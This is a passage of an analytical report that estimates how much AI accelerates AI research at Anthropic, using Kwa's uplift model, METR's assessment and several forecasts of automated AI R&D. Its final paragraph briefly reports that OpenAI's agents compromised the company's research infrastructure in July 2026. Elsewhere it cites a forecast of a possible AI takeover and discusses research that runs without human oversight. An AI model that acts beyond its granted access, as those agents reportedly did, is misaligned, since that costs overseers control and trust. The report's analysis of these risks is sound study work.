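| Substitutability (σ) | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
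| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute, people spend less time coding, so the amount of code can rise eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. When code is a good substitute, people spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same rise.

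Kwa points out that this stability is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold. If output had risen thirtyfold, the uplift would be 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2. The method will become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

### How the estimate could be wrong

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's central estimate from that data is 1.83. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the eightfold rise in output per person, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level. The later models, which raised output to 8 times that level, don't seem much wordier.

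Some of the code may also do little for research. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Such work resembles METR's "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. Adding the correction for wordiness lowers that to 1.84 to 2.08.

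People may also spend their time badly, for instance by coding with agents because they enjoy it, and neglect work that would help more. The table shows the results of the square-root formula, or its equivalent for other values of β, under these objections and some other assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise in useful code | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
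| AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| AI's code is wordier and much of it has little value | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| People now spend 70% of their time coding when 50% would be best | 8 | 2.19 | 1.54 |
| Coding took only 30% of research time before AI | 8 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| Coding took 70% of research time before AI | 8 | 4.29 | 2.23 |
| AI also makes the other work 1.3 times as fast | 8 | 3.22 | 1.90 |

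The 2.5-fold rise in useful code is a guess by Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree with Kwa. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks a single measure can't justify so much confidence in it. Kwa didn't vary the share of time that coding took before AI, which may be the least certain assumption. Changing that share from 30% to 70% more than doubles the uplift.

The eightfold figure also averages over everyone who contributed code in the past year, including people who build products. If their output grew faster than the researchers' did, research sped up less than the model implies. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, which would make the R&D speedup about 1.7.

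### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since measured the pace of progress more directly by examining research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's access was unusually broad, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

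The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
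| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including non-public evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models improved almost as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. The result applies to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and METR is uncertain how closely benchmark scores track ability in ordinary work.

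METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic's recent acceleration could be a one-time gain that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, but Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025.

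If so, the comparison across developers gives a smaller ratio because the earlier period already includes OpenAI's faster pace, and coding agents may have had little to do with either change. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes more of the current pace to AI, partly because of evidence it could not publish.

Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from introducing a larger kind of model would add to that year's gain without raising the pace in later years.

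METR also examined Anthropic's account of how much AI had sped up its own work. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic called the speedup significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

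METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

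### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. This is close to Kwa's 1.77, but Kwa estimates the pace of research, while METR measures the models' capabilities, which also improve when a company uses more computing power to train them.

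Cotra estimates the researcher uplift that METR's result requires. If better algorithms and larger training runs each contributed half of normal progress, and only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to be 3 times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If algorithms contributed two thirds, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in research, so researcher uplift must be the square of this speedup, or 4 to 9. Greenblatt's exponent gives 3.5 to 7.4.

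Researchers working at a faster pace also use up the easier ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore guesses, with great uncertainty, that the current figure is about 10. Kwa's 2.5 describes an earlier period and leaves out help with work other than coding, but the fourfold difference between the results of two plausible methods is still surprising.

More computing power for experiments could explain part of the gap. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute as its researchers became more productive. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company increases research compute by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. An uplift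 of only 2 to 3 could then double or triple algorithmic progress.

Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. This assumes extra computing power is no more expensive than what the company already has. If Anthropic had to take it from paying customers or from training, it probably added less, and AI deserves more credit. The division also depends on the purpose of the calculation. If the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, removing the AI would remove both gains.

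### What people still have to do

Like the speedup in METR's fixed-task pilot, the pace of progress is weak evidence about whether people are needed. An uplift of 4 means each result takes a quarter of the human time it once did. The uplift would be the same whether people spent that time making choices no model would have made or approving what the agents would have done anyway.

METR found that, as of October 2026, AI could not yet produce major advances on its own in the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. People therefore still seem necessary for such advances, but the finding doesn't show whether they supply better ideas, catch errors or provide information the agents lack.

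Comments from Anthropic's researchers suggest that ideas matter. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another researcher says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. When experiments are easy to run, testing many ideas can partly replace research taste. If a mediocre idea has a 10% chance of working, testing ten independent ones gives a 65% chance that at least one works, which beats testing a single idea with a 30% chance. But ten tests use ten times as much computing power, so taste becomes more valuable when computing power is scarce.

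Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become another bottleneck because agents wrote code faster than people could read it. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, so it relieves people of only some of the checking.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. For research to keep accelerating with the same number of people, either the human time per result has to keep falling or the labs have to use more computing power. METR's conclusion therefore matters for how long people will remain necessary, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

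METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment about the points that matter most here. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities work.

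Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public measurements that would fill part of this gap. They would cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee the agents, and how companies allocate computing power. The first of these could show people doing a smaller share of the research each year. Finding out whether the work people still do improves the results would also require running some research projects without them.

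## Forecasts of AI research without people

Anyone forecasting when AI research could run without people has to assume how fast the remaining human work will shrink. Many forecasters start from a measure of what agents can do alone, such as the time horizon, and convert it into a share of research work that no longer needs a person, but this conversion is one of the weakest steps in their forecasts.

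### From time horizons to automation

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote a note for METR on the limits of the measure. He argues doubling an agent's horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if the agent needs half as many interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

Suppose a project would take an engineer 40 hours without AI. With an agent, the engineer spends two hours writing the specification and reviewing the result, and steps in ten times for 12 minutes each, for a total of four hours. A new model then doubles the horizon and halves the number of interventions to five.

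| Minutes per intervention with the new model | Time on five interventions | Total human time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 24 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 36 | 3 hours | 5 hours |

Even if the interventions stay as short as before, human time falls by only a quarter, because the specification and the review take just as long. If each intervention takes twice as long, which could easily happen, the better model saves no human time. It takes a bystander one sentence to correct an agent that keeps repeating a failed command, but when an agent has spent two days speeding up the wrong part of a training step, someone has to work out why the run is barely shorter.

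Kwa writes that to convert horizons into a speedup, researchers would have to measure how long a person spends prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, for a task of a given length and an AI with a given horizon. That requires detailed logs or screen recordings. METR's study of transcripts from its own staff measured some of this time, but didn't include the time people spent reading without typing.

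Some work is worth handing to an agent only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. No such collection exists, so researchers can't use horizons to tell when people could safely stop checking an agent's work.

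Very long horizons are also ambiguous because none of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person. An AI with a three-year horizon might replace an employee who still gets a manager's feedback during those three years, or it might do the whole job without any feedback. Kwa thinks the present tasks don't determine which meaning is right, but a person would have to supervise the AI only in the first case.

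In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, made a rough estimate of researchers' productivity gains from AI time horizons. He took Claude Opus 4.6 to have horizons of 14 hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%. He judged that this should let researchers automate less than half of their work, and so become less than twice as productive, unless they could switch to projects that use huge amounts of basic engineering. He based "less than half" on his own sense of what researchers do all day.

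### Amdahl's law

The step from a share of automated work to a speedup is easier. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at the old speed, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. However large s becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − f). If people must still do 10% of the work at the old speed, the speedup stays below tenfold however fast AI does the rest. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the speedup is 5.3.

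The last few percent of automation therefore matter far more than the first few. Going from no automation to 50% doubles the limit, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100. Two forecasters who both expect "nearly full" automation can therefore predict limits that differ tenfold.

The share f refers to working time before AI. Once agents do 90% of the work that filled that time, researchers spend their whole day on tasks that used to take a tenth of it. A lab whose researchers still work full days may therefore have already automated most of its research. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks.

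The limit holds only for a fixed set of tasks. If agents prepare their results so well that people can judge them in half the time, the tenth of the work left to people becomes a twentieth and the limit rises to 20. People can also replace some of their work with extra experiments. But the law covers only labour. With Greenblatt's exponent and no extra computing power, a tenfold gain in labour would make research about 3.5 times as fast.

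### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a much more detailed model with 33 parameters. Its main measure of progress is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks. By default, the curve for that share levels off at 105%, so it reaches 100% at some finite level of ability and no coding tasks are left for people. If the curve leveled off at exactly 100%, it would never reach that level, and people would always have a few tasks left.

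*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the first milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After that, the model's forecast depends mainly on research taste. Better taste produces more progress from the same experiments, and in the project's August settings the best human researcher's taste was worth about four times the median researcher's. Once AI has better taste than any person, each generation of AI helps produce the next one faster.

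The original version of the model was most sensitive to whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to Kwa, this one parameter can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050. Suppose the horizon has to double ten times and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes the same time, all ten take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 26 months, and the horizon would become infinite at 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, they take 64 months.

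The argument for faster doublings is that an AI able to plan and correct itself over several weeks should be able to do so over several months too. A reader of Todd's post objected that people don't develop that way, since a junior developer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan and guide a million-line program. In this report's terms, long projects need more prioritization and taste, which practice on shorter tasks may not teach.

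The required horizon is also a guess. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He expected the horizon to double every four months instead of every five and a half. Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

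In August the project added a method that extrapolates coding uplift instead of using horizons. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028. Researchers can at least try to measure present-day uplift, unlike the threshold it replaces, but much of the evidence for it comes from surveys in which staff estimate their own speed.

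### METR's simpler model

Kwa built a much smaller model, with eight parameters, for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its treatment of human work fits in two formulas. With L for human labour, C for computing power, S for software efficiency and f for the share of research tasks that AI can do,

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

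In the first formula, people work only on the tasks AI can't do. When AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help. In the second formula, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress turns into further automation. The share f approaches 100% but never reaches it. Research output then raises S by an amount that depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

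In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research and development in 2032. By 2035, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level in most simulations, even though people still do a small share of the work and the simulations leave out superhuman research taste.

The date depends most on v, which describes how much human work disappears with each gain in ability, and on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Kwa's range for 1/v runs from 1.5 to 4.2. At the lower end, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and at the upper end it takes about a 240-million-fold increase. Effective compute was growing roughly 13-fold a year in January 2026 on Kwa's assumptions, and at that steady rate the two increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years.

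Kwa writes that forecasting a date after 2036 requires assuming either a deliberate slowdown or both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. He spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its parameter values educated guesses.

The model is hard to reconcile with Cotra's guess that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift means that AI does at least 90% of the work researchers used to do. Kwa put the share in January at 25% to 50%. Even starting from 50% and with the fastest automation he allows, reaching 90% would take 15 months at the January growth rate, but Cotra made her guess in November. Either the uplift is well below tenfold, or automation has come faster than the model allows.

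### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports on a July 2025 workshop held there. Some experts thought highly automated AI research could bring extreme risks, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Those who expect automation soon mostly extend recent trends. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the share of its research that AI does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. By Amdahl's law, the resulting speedup would depend heavily on how much of the work people still had to do.

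OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), an automated researcher could set its own research questions. It would therefore take over some of the specification and taste that people supply to the intern, but OpenAI describes it as still working under human supervision.

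In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

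Lifland and colleagues used several methods, with these results for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
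| Tom Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods use Anthropic's data and some rely on its staff's estimates. Davidson's model also assumes that software improvements alone can produce runaway progress.

The first row has a different problem. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Keeping only the simulations that match that acceleration relies on the few in which unusual parameter values produced it. The mismatch could equally mean that the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold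 acceleration in May, the forecast date moved later.

The 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI causes. Under Tadepalli's lower estimate, the same doubled pace means AI speeds up progress only 1.3-fold.

### What could hold progress back

Sceptics of these dates expect one of the remaining inputs to be hard to automate. Research taste is an obvious candidate, since METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful. But in Kwa's simpler model, automation reaches 99% in 2032 without any special progress in taste, and he thinks the early stages of taste are continuous with the planning that coding already involves. The experiments described earlier also cast doubt on whether human taste is very hard to match.

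Slow feedback could limit progress even if AI had excellent taste, because a better training method helps only after a company has used it to train a model. If training and testing a model takes two months, a company can produce only six generations a year, however quickly it comes up with ideas. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Slow feedback affects progress after the Superhuman AI Researcher more than it affects when that researcher arrives, since the straight-line forecast of taste gives 2027 without assuming any further acceleration.

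Unclear goals are the sceptics' best-documented concern. Naam found that the horizons in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, were over 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work at 80% reliability. If horizons on real work are shorter than METR-style estimates by a constant factor of 33, Naam's ratio for OpenAI, the forecasts would be delayed by five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. More seriously, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, but four months of data from one company can't establish the trend.

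Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a narrower objection. METR's assessment concerns the automation of AI research, and an AI superhuman at that research might not soon match top experts at nearly everything else, because progress elsewhere may depend on data that only comes from work outside AI labs. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear measures of success will be a bottleneck, but hasn't settled the question. Even if he is right, AI research itself could still go on without people, because labs can often score the results.

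Computing power could also be a bottleneck, and OpenAI expects it may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. But in Kwa's model, the relative importance of labour and computing power has little effect on the forecast date, because both grow quickly. He assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If investors stopped paying for that growth, the forecast would be much less well supported.

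### Greenblatt, Cotra and other forecasters

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. That he still put full automation below 30% shows how much he thinks it depends on work that is harder to check. He described his guesses as unstable, and they predate METR's assessment.

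Ajeya Cotra's view changed a good deal between April and November. In April she thought that if agents replaced everyone at the AI companies, they would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expected agents to make some progress alone within a couple of years, and to matter more than people after perhaps another two. After METR's assessment, she wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with each gain in researchers' speed bringing the next gain sooner. She called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years.

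Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also cites the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months.

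### Which forecasts were too slow or too fast

Forecasters have erred in both directions, though lately most have been too slow.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: pace of progress on measurable quantities | Too fast. Progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, later revised to 75% |
| Greenblatt, early 2025: an eight-hour horizon by August was plausible | Too fast. METR's estimates for GPT-5 were two to four hours |
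| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year | Too slow. Reports in November put it at about a work week |
| Greenblatt, for 2026: a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times from AI | Too slow, if METR's assessment is right |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November | Too slow, if METR's assessment is right |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a takeoff during 2027. They considered that the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they did not forecast that a takeoff in 2027 was more likely than not. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded the scenario's quantitative predictions and calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration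 due to AI five months ahead of the scenario, so the scenario can be judged right or wrong depending on the measure.

Greenblatt's forecast for 2025 was partly wrong. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) notes that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but without the large jump he had considered possible.

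Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd also underestimated it. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

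This record is a reason to take the companies' dates seriously, but it mostly concerns abilities that benchmarks can measure. No forecast of research without people has come due yet, though one from Redwood Research soon will. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Three milestones

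A forecast of "full automation" can mean that AI will be able to do research unattended, that it will do research better alone than with people, or that labs will actually let it work alone. Cotra (2026) names the first two in *Six milestones for AI automation*. Here, H, AI and HAI stand for the pace of research by people alone, by AI alone and by both together.

| Term | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
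| Adequacy | AI alone makes some progress | AI > 0 |
| Parity | Removing AI would slow research more than removing people | AI > H |
| Supremacy | Removing people would speed research up | AI > HAI |

Cotra's earlier definition of full automation falls between parity and supremacy. It requires that a company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25% (AI > 0.75 × HAI).

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is closest to parity because it compares AI alone with people alone. Suppose the best human researchers make one unit of progress a month without AI, agents make two without people, and together they make six. A company with these agents has reached the milestone, because it would rather keep them than the people, but firing the people would still cut its progress by two thirds. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, people could still account for most of the difference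 in speed between a slow lab and a fast one.

AI agents may reach adequacy, the point at which they can just manage AI research without people, before anyone notices. Cotra points out that no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

Whether a lab does better without people depends on what it needs most. In chess, a person who defers to the computer on every move adds labor but doesn't harm the result. In research, people could improve every project and still slow the lab down. Suppose agents finish a project in two days, and a human review takes a third day and makes the result 10% more valuable. Without review, the lab produces half a project's worth of value a day. With review, it produces 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37. A lab that cared only about pace would drop the review, but it would keep it if it needed each result to be right.

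Labs may not hand research over to AI as soon as AI can do it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt specified that his probability was for the capability existing, and that companies might not use it or might not deploy it fully. A lab under pressure from competitors could hand research over before supremacy, accepting worse results for lower costs. A lab could also keep people in charge long after supremacy, because somebody has to answer for what the agents do.

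Anthropic writes that AI able to design and develop its own successor is "not inevitable". OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that whether and how to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that a partial restriction may do little to slow research overall. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the research OpenAI tracked fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.
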